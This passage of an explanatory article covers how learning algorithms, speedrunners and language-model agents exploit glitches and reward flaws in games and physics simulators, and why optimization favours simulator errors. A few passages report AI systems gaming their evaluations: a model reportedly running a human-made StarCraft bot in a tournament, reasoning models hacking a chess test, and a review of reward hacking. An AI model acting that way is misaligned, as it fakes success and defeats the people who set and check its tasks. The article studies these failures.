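# How optimizers discover and exploit unintended mechanics in games and physics simulators

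## Simulators, optimizers and glitches: the basic ideas

In the 1980s arcade game Q*bert, an orange creature hops around a pyramid of platforms and changes their colour. A learning algorithm at the University of Freiburg, playing the Atari version, found a sequence of moves after which the game never advances to the next level. The platforms blink, and the player keeps earning points for as long as play continues. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that the trick raised the best score for such programs from around 24,000 points to nearly a million.

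A glitch is behaviour that a program permits but its makers did not intend. Players have collected glitches for decades because some of them save time. Researchers keep running into them because their algorithms train in simulated worlds, where they can make many attempts easily and a fall breaks nothing. An optimizer is any process that searches hard for behaviour with a high score, whether it is a human, an algorithm or a mixture of the two. An engine exploit, such as the Q*bert trick, is a strategy whose high score depends on a glitch in the simulated world when the scoring rule itself is sound.

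### The simulator as an update rule

A simulator is a program that computes the next state of a game or physical system from its present state and an input. The state is everything the program keeps in memory about the situation: positions, speeds, remaining lives, the level number. The input is whatever the player or controller does at that instant. Write *s* for the state, *a* for the input and *f* for the program's rule, and the whole thing is one line:

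*s*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

The program applies *f* to the current state, uses the result as the new state, and repeats. Each repetition advances time by a fixed amount, the time step, which game players call a frame. The engine is the part of *f* that applies the rules for movement, contact and so on.

Suppose someone drops a simulated ball from a height of one metre. Sixty times a second, a minimal engine adds a little downward speed to account for gravity and then moves the ball at its new speed. After 27 steps the ball is about 3 centimetres below ground level, and after a full second it is about 4 metres below and still accelerating. The arithmetic is correct, but the program has no ground until a programmer adds a line that compares the ball's height with zero and stops the ball if it is lower. Even then, the ground stops only the objects that this check detects.

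Lines like that one determine what is solid, what uses up resources and what is forbidden in a simulated world. People rarely notice this because they expect the world to work in a certain way and act accordingly without thinking. A program that searches for a high score has no such expectations and is "bound only by what is actually implemented" (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026, *AI Finds A Way*).

People assume that walls block movement. In NERO, a 2005 game whose robots evolve while the player watches, players put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game's engine. People also assume that movement takes effort. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, and some swam at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body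 parts. His simulator approximated motion crudely, and during fast movements its errors accumulated and propelled the creatures without effort.

The assumption that players will play fair is harder to notice. For a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. Lehman and colleagues describe all three cases, and in none of them did the program break a written rule.

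A game's makers can't check for every glitch beforehand by trying every possible input. A Super Nintendo controller has twelve buttons, which makes 4,096 combinations per frame, including some that a player could not physically press. Sixty frames, about a second of play, allow roughly 10^217 different input sequences. Reading the code has limits too, because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, the only way to predict what many programs will do is to run them.

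### The optimizers

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task repeatedly and adjusts its policy, the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. It receives a reward, a number that a designer has attached to certain events, such as +1 for a win at chess or the points in an Atari game. The policy often starts out close to random. When a series of actions earns more reward than usual, the algorithm makes those actions more likely, and after enough repetitions the resulting policy can beat any human player. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, E[*r*(1) + *r*(2) + … + *r*(*T*)], where *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t* (many versions count later rewards for less). This total doesn't include the designer's intentions, so a point earned through a glitch counts as much as one earned through good play.

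Evolutionary search copies a population of candidates with small random changes, scores each copy with a fitness function, uses the best ones to produce the next generation, and repeats. The fitness function serves the same purpose as reward in reinforcement learning. For a walking robot, it might be the distance covered before the first fall. The method doesn't require knowing why a candidate scored well, so researchers can use it to evolve bodies, electronic circuits and computer programs as well as policies. The Freiburg team produced its Q*bert player with evolution strategies, a decades-old version of this method.

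Speedrunners try to finish a game as fast as possible, in categories that may allow or ban glitches. Some of them build a tool-assisted speedrun, or TAS, which is a recorded sequence of inputs for an emulator, a program that imitates a game console. The author advances the game one frame at a time, saves the state, tries something, and reloads if it goes badly. Challenger's *SNES Prince of Persia "warp glitch" in 07:15.383* (2026), submitted in October, runs for 26,166 frames at about 60.1 frames per second. Challenger recorded over earlier work 62,095 times, more than twice for every frame in the finished run. A glitch in the first minute skips 15 levels. Challenger also had to choose what to minimize, and picked time on the game's own clock over real time.

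This human search can go on for decades. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems can speedrun, mentions a glitch in Super Mario Bros. that a speedrunner discovered 40 years after the game came out.

The AI systems in that test are language-model agents, the newest of these optimizers. In such an agent, software gives a large language model the state of the game, the model writes an action or a short program, and the software runs it and returns the result. Hawking (2026), in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, describes four agents based on Google's Gemini 4 that finished Minecraft in just over a day of play, at a cost of about $520, and wrote 2,783 JavaScript programs along the way. These agents start with extensive general knowledge and may need no training on the game. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, put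 one into an unfamiliar 3D role-playing game at Riot Games, where it reached long-range goals by exploring and filed bug tickets about the difficulties it met. Another testing agent, in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025), found four previously unknown bugs in online role-playing games, including one that let the character pass through walls and floors into an empty void.

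An agent that writes and runs programs can sometimes exploit the set-up around a game rather than the game's own engine. During a 2026 StarCraft tournament, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly downloaded and ran a leading bot written by humans, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026). Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, found that some models told to beat a chess engine often hacked the test instead. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports mixed results on whether more capable models do this more.

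### Reward flaws and engine exploits

An optimizer can also behave in ways its designers didn't intend without exploiting a glitch. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route but none for getting around the course. OpenAI researchers used these points as the reward, assuming they would reflect good racing. The trained agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20 percent higher than that of human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

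The problem was a reward flaw, a scoring rule that rewards something other than what its designer wanted. Nothing in that account suggests that the game malfunctioned. Retellings tend to be unclear about whose scoring rule it was. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that trainers add to guide learning towards the real goal. In OpenAI's account, the points belong to the game, and the researchers' mistake was to treat them as a measure of racing.

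One way to tell a reward flaw from an engine exploit is to imagine the program repaired so that it does everything its makers intended, and ask whether the trick would still work. In a repaired Q*bert, the second level would start on time and the agent would not get the million points. CoastRunners has no bug to repair, so the boat would keep circling. Sims's creatures include an example of each. On land, he scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Real towers fall over too, so the flaw was in the score rather than the physics. He fixed it by letting each creature collapse before the measurement began. The twitching swimmers, however, exploited faulty physics. Swimming speed was a reasonable thing to reward, but with correct physics they would have swum very slowly.

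Imagining the repair doesn't always show whether the reward or the simulated world is at fault, because the two define the task together. Dharna and colleagues call the border between these flaws "necessarily fuzzy". One of their cases comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a research benchmark of small battles, where learning agents ran out of the zone in which they controlled their troops. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently on their behalf. The researchers changed the code at the boundary, which makes this look like a fault in the environment. They could as easily have added a penalty for leaving the zone, which would have made the same behaviour look like a reward flaw.

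The first version of OpenAI's simulated hide-and-seek game, in which agents later learned to "surf" on boxes, had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and also added a penalty for going too far outside it. Sorting cases by how somebody fixed them therefore reflects the engineer's preferences as well as the fault.

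Sometimes the simulator and the score can't be separated because they are the same code. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with the physicists' energy model as both the simulated physics and the fitness function. The search put all the atoms on the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the programmers asked why the physics model had allowed it. Both complaints were about the energy model. After a patch, the search found another impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

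### Reference systems

We measure a simulator's errors against the system it represents, called its reference system. How much an error matters depends on what that system is. For a robot simulator, it is the actual robot and the floor it walks on. For an emulator, it is the original console. Tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) authors can check their work by feeding the recorded inputs into a real console's controller ports, and some tricks turn out to work only in the emulator.

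A game that people play for its own sake may have no reference system. Q*bert's blinking platforms, for example, can be compared with what the designers intended, but not with a real system that the game is meant to reproduce. However, researchers usually run Atari games in an emulator, which does have a reference system, the original console, and may reproduce it inaccurately.

Any high score from a simulator raises the questions of whether the behaviour transfers, meaning it works in the reference system, and whether it is legitimate, meaning it counts as success for the people who set the task. An experiment can settle whether a behaviour transfers, but legitimacy depends on what the task was for. Krakovna and colleagues observe that if an Atari game serves only to test whether an algorithm can find high scores, exploiting a loophole is unimportant and even a good sign, but it's a failure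 if someone wants a robot to stack Lego bricks. In their example, a robot arm was rewarded for the height of a red brick's bottom face, and it flipped the brick over instead of stacking it.

A behaviour can work in the reference system and still be unacceptable. Dharna and colleagues describe how a controller trained by reinforcement learning held the plasma steady in a real fusion reactor in Lausanne, which the resident physicists had doubted was possible. It used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, and the physicists were so worried about the mechanical strain that they asked the team never to use that strategy again.

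Strange behavior isn't good evidence of a glitch either. When researchers searched for ways a damaged six-legged robot might walk, they included the case in which no foot ever touches the ground, expecting to find no solution. The search produced a simulated robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which is odd but breaks no law of physics. Krakovna and colleagues place such surprises on a spectrum that runs from the flipped brick to Move 37, an unorthodox move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and that experts came to admire. They concede that there is no objective way to draw the line.

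### The main collections of cases

Most of the machine examples above come from three collections. Lehman and colleagues asked for examples on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32, with the submitters as co-authors. Their headings "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging" correspond fairly well to reward flaws and engine exploits, and they had the impression that misspecified fitness functions were the more common surprise. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list since April 2018, which grew from 30 examples to about 60 in two years. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues added 26 accounts from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new and come directly from the people involved, while the rest draw on interviews and earlier publications.

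Most of these stories used to circulate as laboratory folklore, so first-hand accounts are an improvement. But the collections are less independent than they look. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both the 2018 and 2026 papers, and Krakovna, whose list includes cases from the 2018 paper, is an author of the 2026 one. All three collections also consist of cases chosen because they were surprising. They leave out the many experiments in which the robot simply learned to walk, so they can't be used to estimate how often a search ends in an exploit.

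## How people, learning algorithms and language models search for glitches

Searching for glitches means trying something, checking what happened and trying again. Simulators suit this kind of search because restoring an earlier state exactly and supplying the same inputs produces the same result. Tool-assisted speedrunners, learning algorithms and language-model agents all rely on this repeatability, but they differ in what they know about the game, how many attempts they can make and how much of the program they can observe.

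### Building a tool-assisted run

Doom players began making tool-assisted speedruns around 1999, using a modified version of the game that let them record in slow motion and over several sessions. Most people who make these speedruns now work in an emulator. For PC games, they can use a program such as libTAS, which gives them similar control.

To get a character across a pit sooner, an author stops the emulator a few frames before the jump and saves the state, which copies the console's entire memory. The author then chooses which buttons to hold, advances one frame, reads the character's position and speed from memory, and repeats. When the character lands, the author notes the frame number, reloads the saved state and presses jump one frame later. If the character lands sooner this time, the author keeps the new inputs and continues from there.

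Advancing a game frame by frame removes the limit of human reaction time. A frame on the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) lasts about 17 milliseconds, and hardly anyone can hit a chosen frame reliably at full speed. Saved states let a player retry after a failure without replaying everything that came before. They also allow controlled experiments, in which two attempts start from an identical state and differ by a single button press.

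Memory displays show things that are hard to see on screen. In the TASVideos forum thread *Your glitch discoveries*, one poster noticed that a character's horizontal speed behaved differently depending on how many frames a pause lasted. The thread also describes a search for ways through walls in the Game Boy game Trip World. Some enemies push the player sideways and add speed for one frame, which is sometimes enough to put the player inside a wall. Watching the memory address for horizontal speed "helped a lot" in the search.

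Authors can also write a script that tries inputs automatically, but the time needed for an exhaustive search grows quickly with the number of frames. An NES controller has eight buttons, which makes 256 combinations per frame. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) puts the time needed to emulate one frame at about half a millisecond. At that speed, one process could try every input sequence for three frames in about 2 hours and 20 minutes, and for four frames in about 25 days. Scripts are more useful for narrow problems, such as finding the best of the next 60 frames to jump on, which takes only 60 attempts.

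Submissions to TASVideos list a rerecord count, the number of times the author went back and recorded over earlier inputs. Challenger's Prince of Persia run, with more than two rerecords per frame, is at the high end. *styng's PC Sonic Mania "Encore Mode" in 27:23.417* (styng, 2026) lists 26,499 rerecords for 98,605 frames, about one for every four frames. *CyanBeast1's SNES Super Mario All-Stars* (CyanBeast1, 2026) lists only 1,774 for 90,470 frames, yet the run reaches an ending of The Lost Levels other than the two that players had long known. The count measures how much an author polished a run, but it is a poor measure of how hard the run's glitches were to find.

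People find some glitches without looking for them. ChucJo (2026), in *ChucJo's NES Solar Jetman*, reports finding a new one "by complete accident" during ordinary speedrun attempts. In Solar Jetman, the player's pod tows objects on a tether. If the console's processor interrupts the game at the wrong moment while the game is handling a collision, the pod can tether things the designers never meant it to carry, including an empty object slot. ChucJo then built a new tool-assisted run around the glitch, with 21,920 rerecords.

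### How speedrunners share their findings

A finished run is a list of button presses with a note of the game version and emulator, so it takes up very little space. Anyone with the same software can replay it to check that it reaches the end, but it may fail in a different set-up. If the emulator differs slightly, the character can arrive somewhere a frame late, and every later input then applies to the wrong situation. For this reason, *SpeedrunBench* had to adapt and verify community runs before using them, according to an earlier preprint.

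TASVideos grew out of a site that Joel Yliluoma, known as Bisqwit, started after a 2003 video of a Super Mario Bros. 3 run caused an argument, because many viewers had not heard of tool-assisted play and thought it was cheating. Each published run now has a page that links to the author's notes, a discussion and the run it replaced. For example, *NES Lode Runner by adelikat in 13:40.249* (adelikat, 2026) beat the previous version by eight frames, about 0.13 seconds. The site also keeps resource pages for particular games, and many speedrunning communities maintain wikis with memory addresses, known glitches and instructions for reproducing the glitches.

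These records let one person build on another's discovery. In March 2025, someone found a new way to crash The Lost Levels, a Super Mario Bros. sequel released in Japan in 1986. Speedrunners and makers of tool-assisted runs spent about a month considering how to use it, according to *Mario's Next ACE*, an article on speedrun.com. They turned the crash into a way to run their own code inside the game, which saves 17 seconds in the final level. The best players were already finishing the whole game in under eight minutes.

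### Learning from the score alone

A reinforcement learner usually starts without any of this knowledge. A simple version plays many games with some randomness in its choices, then adjusts *θ*, the list of numbers that defines its policy:

Δ*θ* = *α* Σ (*R*(*t*) − *b*) ∇ log *π*(*a*(*t*) | *s*(*t*))

Here *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, and changing *θ* in the direction ∇ log *π* makes that action more likely. *R*(*t*) is the reward collected from step *t* onwards, *b* is a typical value of that reward, and *α* controls the size of the change. When *R*(*t*) is below *b*, the change is reversed, making the action less likely.

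An evolution strategy, the method that produced the million-point Q*bert player, can ignore individual actions altogether. Its random changes are noise added to copies of *θ*, and once the copies have played, it moves *θ* towards the best few:

*θ* ← *θ* + *σ* Σ *w*(*i*) *ε*(*i*)

The sum runs over the best copies, *ε*(*i*) is the noise added to copy *i*, and *σ* is the size of the noise. The weights *w*(*i*) are largest for the copies with the highest scores.

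Both methods can pick up a glitch only after a trial triggers it by chance and scores better as a result. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, so a player choosing at random would produce a particular sequence of five about once in 1.9 million tries. The search can find the sequence in stages if the first two or three actions already raise the score, but it may never find it if only the complete sequence does. One lucky trial can be enough, because the algorithm then makes the same behaviour more common, and a search over many candidates tends to favour errors that raise the score.

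### Murphy's NES program

Tom Murphy's 2013 program falls between a tool-assisted author and a learning algorithm. Murphy presented the working program on April Fools' Day at SIGBOVIK, a joke conference. It plays NES games using the console's 2,048 bytes of general memory and a short recording of a person playing. It has no description of the rules or the goal, and it doesn't use the screen image.

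The first part of the program, learnfun, uses the recording to work out what progress looks like. The recording for Super Mario Bros. was about 4,000 frames long, a little over a minute. Murphy assumed that winning means some number in memory goes up, such as the score or Mario's position. A single number isn't always enough, because the level number falls when the player advances from World 1-4 to World 2-1. The program therefore compares lists of numbers in dictionary order. Given a list of memory addresses *L*, memory *A* counts as less than memory *B* if *A* has the smaller value at the first address in *L* where the two differ. If *L* has the world number first and the level number second, 1-4 counts as less than 2-1.

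learnfun builds many such lists by adding addresses one at a time, as long as the ordering never goes down over a chosen part of the recording. Some lists cover the whole recording, some a tenth of it, and others only every hundredth frame, to catch slow progress without the noise. Each list then gets a weight:

weight(*L*) = *V*(last frame) − *V*(first frame)

*V* is a number from 0 to 1 that shows how high the list's value in a frame ranks among all the values the list took in the recording. A list that starts low and finishes high gets a large weight, and the program ignores any list whose weight would be negative.

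The second part, playfun, chooses the buttons. Murphy first had it try all 256 inputs on every frame and keep the best, but Mario did no more than twitch in place, because one frame of input rarely changes anything by the next frame. He then cut his own recorded play into ten-frame pieces and let the program recombine them. The final version keeps 40 possible futures, each a sequence of 50 to 800 frames of input. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a candidate move, tries every candidate followed by each of the futures, and plays the candidate with the best prospects. It then discards the worst futures, replaces some with altered copies of the best one, and starts again.

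That comes to 1,600 simulated continuations for every ten frames of play. If the futures average 400 frames, the program emulates about 640,000 frames to choose ten. At half a millisecond per frame, with the work spread over the 12 processes that Murphy's computer could run at once, 1,000 frames of finished play would take about 45 minutes, which is close to the hour or so that Murphy reports.

The clearest glitch it used involves stomping on enemies. Super Mario Bros. treats contact with an enemy as a stomp whenever Mario is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. In one run, Mario bounced off a Goomba, a small walking enemy, and rose towards the feet of another. His jump peaked just before they touched, so he was already falling, and the game gave him a second bounce, which carried him to a platform he could not otherwise have reached. This was an engine exploit because in a repaired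 game the second Goomba would have hurt him.

Other bugs trapped the program. In World 1-2 it kept sending Mario onto a ledge with four coins and a dead end, where he jumped against the wall until time ran out. The game has bugs that let the screen scroll slightly while Mario gets nowhere, and the program counted those tiny scrolls as progress. Murphy spent about six weekends on the problem and added a backtracking system, which didn't help. While writing the paper, he found an error in his code for the weights. Once he fixed it, Mario collected the coins and jumped straight back down.

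The program played Tetris terribly. It dropped pieces as soon as it could, probably because each placement earns a few points, and it never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. The pause button worked as Nintendo intended, although people sometimes describe this as a glitch. The fault was in the inferred goal, which rewarded rising numbers and didn't require the program to keep playing. The program also paused Bubble Bobble for about a thousand frames, and used the delay to search possible futures until it found a good one. It then unpaused and quickly killed three monsters.

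### SpeedrunBench

Language-model agents have much more background knowledge than Murphy's program. *SpeedrunBench*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Patronus AI and two universities, tests whether that helps them play fast. It has nine games:

- three platform games: Super Mario Bros., Super Mario Land and SuperTux
- two role-playing games: Pokémon Blue/Red and Tuxemon
- two racing games: Mario Kart 64 and SuperTuxKart
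- the maze game Astray
- the strategy game Civilization I

SuperTux, Tuxemon and SuperTuxKart are open-source games similar to the famous ones. The researchers included them because models are less likely to have read about their routes and records in training.

In the online setting, an agent looks at the current picture and chooses the next action or short series of actions. The two offline settings are closer to tool-assisted speedrunning. The agent writes a list of inputs, one for each frame, and the software replays it. The agent then learns how many frames the run took or, if the run failed, how far it got, but receives no pictures. In the from-scratch setting, the agent has to find a working route itself, while in the seeded setting it starts from a slow but successful run. Agents usually had 200 turns, with one submission per turn. The ten models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol,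 Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and two versions each of GLM and DeepSeek-V4.

No agent matched a human world record, and even the best model took more than twice the record time on average. In online Pokémon, Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames to earn the first badge, GPT-5.6 Sol needed 283,474 and Grok 4.6 needed 477,140. The record is about 40,435 frames. Opus 5 took about 44 minutes, and its whole team fainted twice. Kimi K3 never earned the badge.

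Giving the agents a slow example run held them back. On SuperTux, every run that started from the 9,498-frame example finished within 12 percent of that time, the fastest in 8,412 frames. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9,428 frames with the example but only 1,918 without it. Pokémon runs that started from an example improved on it by less than 1 percent. However, agents were more likely to fail without an example. GLM 5.2 finished the SuperTux level only when it had one, and no model completed Mario Kart 64 without one.

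*SpeedrunBench* reports that the result closest to a record came from the from-scratch SuperTux runs, at 118 percent of the record time. When the researchers let agents test up to 200 candidate runs within each turn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro escaped the slow seed and finished in 1,847 frames, which the paper says is within 7 percent of the record. The two percentages seem to use different baselines. If the first refers to the 1,918-frame run, it implies a record of about 1,625 frames, while the second implies about 1,726. The record is 26.98 seconds, so one calculation may have assumed 60 frames per second and the other 64. Measured against the 1,726-frame figure, the from-scratch run was about 11 percent slower than the record.

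Extra testing improved results greatly, whichever baseline is right. All four models that tried it on SuperTux finished at least four times faster than they had from the same seed without it. On Super Mario Land, GLM 5.2 came within 3 percent of the record after 114 hours and about 220,000 test runs. A limit of 200 turns with 200 tests each would allow only 40,000 runs, and the earlier preprint describes the number of tests as unlimited.

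GPT-5.6 Sol also cut three frames from Bisqwit's 2003 tool-assisted run of Super Mario Bros., which was 18,834 frames long. The paper calls the original near-optimal, but even the improved run takes about 5 minutes and 13 seconds, while the fastest tool-assisted runs now take about 4 minutes and 57 seconds.

The paper reports no case of an agent finding a new glitch or cheating the scorer. It doesn't describe a systematic check of the runs for glitches, so agents may have used some that nobody noticed. The offline score comes from replaying button presses in the game, which leaves less room for cheating than a test in which the agent controls the opponent's files or reports its own result. The Mario Kart 64 result is more informative, because the record uses a shortcut that skips most of the track and no model used it. In Pokémon, an agent that knew a useful glitch could also have gained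 an advantage, because the record used for comparison comes from a category that bans glitches.

People found both the Super Mario Bros. glitch that *SpeedrunBench* cites and the Solar Jetman glitch. It is unclear whether an AI system has found a new glitch that speedrunners have adopted. But language-model agents can find bugs when asked to, as the game-testing agent that walked through walls did.

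### Knowledge, attempts and observation

| Searcher | Knowledge at the start | Attempts | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-assisted author | The game, earlier runs and known glitches | 1,774 to 62,095 rerecords in four 2026 runs | Picture and memory |
| Reinforcement learner | Usually nothing about the game | Often millions of frames | Reward, plus the picture or selected numbers |
| Evolution strategy | Usually nothing about the game | One or more games per copy in every generation | The same, but selection uses only the score |
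| Murphy's program | A short recording of human play | About 1,600 continuations per ten frames | Memory, without the picture |
| Offline agent in *SpeedrunBench* | Whatever the model learned in training | Usually 200 runs, or up to about 220,000 with extra testing | Success, frame count or furthest progress |

These numbers aren't directly comparable, because one rerecord may test an idea that took an author a week to work out, while most of Murphy's continuations were random. But the numbers help explain why the language models did so much better with extra testing. With one submission per turn, an agent had about as many attempts as a tool-assisted author might make at a few difficult jumps.

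People can also investigate a glitch before it is useful, an advantage that a larger budget doesn't give learning algorithms. These algorithms keep what raises the score, and they learn to avoid crashes because a crash normally ends the attempt. The players of The Lost Levels saw a crash that was useless in itself, suspected they could control it, and spent a month finding out how.

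## Why optimization favours a simulator's errors

Learning algorithms keep whatever raises the score, but a policy can score well in a simulator either because it is good or because the simulator overrates it. Write *V*(*π*) for the score that policy *π* would get in the reference system, and *e*(*π*) for the simulator's error on that policy:

simulated score(*π*) = *V*(*π*) + *e*(*π*)

Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score favours both a high true value *V* and a large positive simulator error *e*. Even if the simulator is unbiased, with errors that average zero over all the candidates, policies with negative errors rarely score highest, so the chosen policy's error is usually positive.

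### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose every candidate is truly worth 100 points, and the simulator's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. About two thirds of the candidates then score between 95 and 105. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how many standard deviations the highest of *n* such draws lies above the mean, on average:

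(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)^4

This comes to 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 4.87 for a million. The best of 1,000 candidates therefore appears to score about 116 and the best of a million about 124, although neither is better than a candidate picked at random. Running the winner again in the same simulator won't reveal this, because the simulator repeats the same error and returns the same score.

Errors of this kind inflate scores by only about 8 more points when the search is a thousand times larger. If one candidate in 100,000 also triggers a glitch worth 500 points, a search of *n* candidates finds the glitch at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*.

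| Candidates tried | Best score without the glitch | Chance of finding the glitch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 116 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 119 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 122 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 124 | 99.995% |

As this search grew, the best score would rise by a few points and then jump to about 600, even though the simulator was equally faulty throughout. The glitch raises the average candidate's score by only 0.005 points, so a check on a few hundred random policies would almost certainly miss it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make the same point about simulators learned from data. A simulator can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. They propose judging a simulator by the largest gap between true and simulated value over all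 the policies of interest.

In practice, candidates also differ in true worth. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 as well, half of the winner's apparent lead is real when there is no glitch. The best of 1,000 candidates appears to score about 123 and is truly worth about 111. Without the glitch, the best of a million would be worth about 117. With the glitch, about ten of the million candidates trigger it, and one of those ten wins. The winner appears to score around 610, five times as high as the best of 1,000, but is worth about 105, so the larger search produces a worse policy.

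Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that when rewards were flawed, more powerful agents often earned more of the reward they were trained on and less of the one their designers wanted. In several cases, a more capable agent switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward dropped sharply. Something similar can happen with flaws in game and physics engines. In the dungeon game NetHack, stronger agents found an exploit that weaker ones had missed. In Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running robot, one optimizer found a cartwheel that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator, according to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022).

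The arithmetic above treats candidates as independent random draws, but learning algorithms follow gradients and build on partial successes. Suppose the glitch takes two steps, and a random candidate gets each one right about once in 316 tries, and both right about once in 100,000. If the first step alone raises the score, a learner needs only about 632 tries, 316 for each step. If the first step lowers the score, the learner may never find the glitch. Successive policies also resemble one another, so a million training episodes may cover far fewer than a million different behaviours. The percentages in the table therefore apply only to random search, although a learner's score can still jump when the reward comes all at once.

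### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts met the same problem when ranking options by their estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, three options have the same true value and the estimates have a standard deviation of one, so the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average.

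The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ more, because errors then decide the choice less often. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives a disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00, which understated the curse because of a faulty simulation.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand. In the example where true scores and errors both have a standard deviation of 5, the adjustment halves every candidate's distance from 100. This correctly lowers the 123-point winner to about 111, but it lowers the 610-point winner only to 355, although its true score is about 105. The adjustment fails there because it assumes that all errors are normally distributed, so an analyst would have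 to allow for rare, enormous errors in advance.

Halving every distance also leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, so the same policy still ranks first. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes a related criticism of some recent corrections, which fix the estimate of a policy's performance but can't help find a better policy.

### Simulation optimization bias

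In robotics, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimization bias. They treat the simulator's physical parameters *ξ*, such as masses and friction, as uncertain, and sample *n* versions of the simulator. Training then looks for the policy parameters *θ* with the highest average score over the sample:

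*Ĵ*(*θ*) = (1/*n*) Σ *J*(*θ*, *ξ*(*i*))

The bias is the difference between the best score in the sample, on average, and the best score that any policy could achieve over all possible versions:

bias = E[max *Ĵ*(*θ*)] − max E[*J*(*θ*, *ξ*)]

Both maxima are taken over *θ*. The bias can't be negative, because the highest score in any sample is at least as high as that of the truly best policy, whose score is right on average. The expected bias also falls or stays the same as the sample size *n* grows.

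In the paper's illustration, a person about to be shot straight up from a catapult, on either Mars or Venus, sets the spring to fly as low as possible. Each planet has a setting that gives a height of zero, but no single setting does so on both. With only one sampled planet, the optimizer always finds that planet's setting and predicts a height of zero metres. With 30 samples, the bias is about 0.9 metres.

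The optimizer's curse is the average amount by which the winning policy's estimate exceeds its true value, while the simulation optimization bias is the average amount by which that estimate exceeds the true value of the best policy available. The winner's true value can't be higher than the best policy's, so the curse is at least as large as the bias. When every candidate has a true value of 100, the two are equal, at about 16 points for a search of 1,000 candidates.

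Sampling more simulators reduces only the errors that differ between them. The theory assumes the real system is another draw from the same distribution, but a missing collision check in the shared code would appear in every simulator.

Muratore and colleagues also tried their policies on two real balancing machines. Policies trained in a single simulator had solved the simulated tasks but failed on the machines in all but two trials. Those trained by domain randomization, across many varied simulators, mostly worked. The result fits the idea that training favours policies that exploit a simulator's errors, but the first group may also have failed because they hadn't been trained with slightly different friction or delays. In their 2021 review, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on whatever the simulator models poorly.

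### Reversed rankings

An optimizer only needs to know which policies are better than which. If a simulator gives every policy 50 points too many, the best one still wins. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define exploitation by order instead of by the size of the error. Their definition compares two transition models, which are rules giving the probability of each next state. Keep the reward the same and let *J*(*T*, *π*) be the expected total reward of policy *π* under transition model *T*. Two models *T* and *T*′ are exploitable if there is a pair of policies *π* and *π*′ for which

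*J*(*T*, *π*) > *J*(*T*, *π*′) and *J*(*T*′, *π*′) > *J*(*T*′, *π*)

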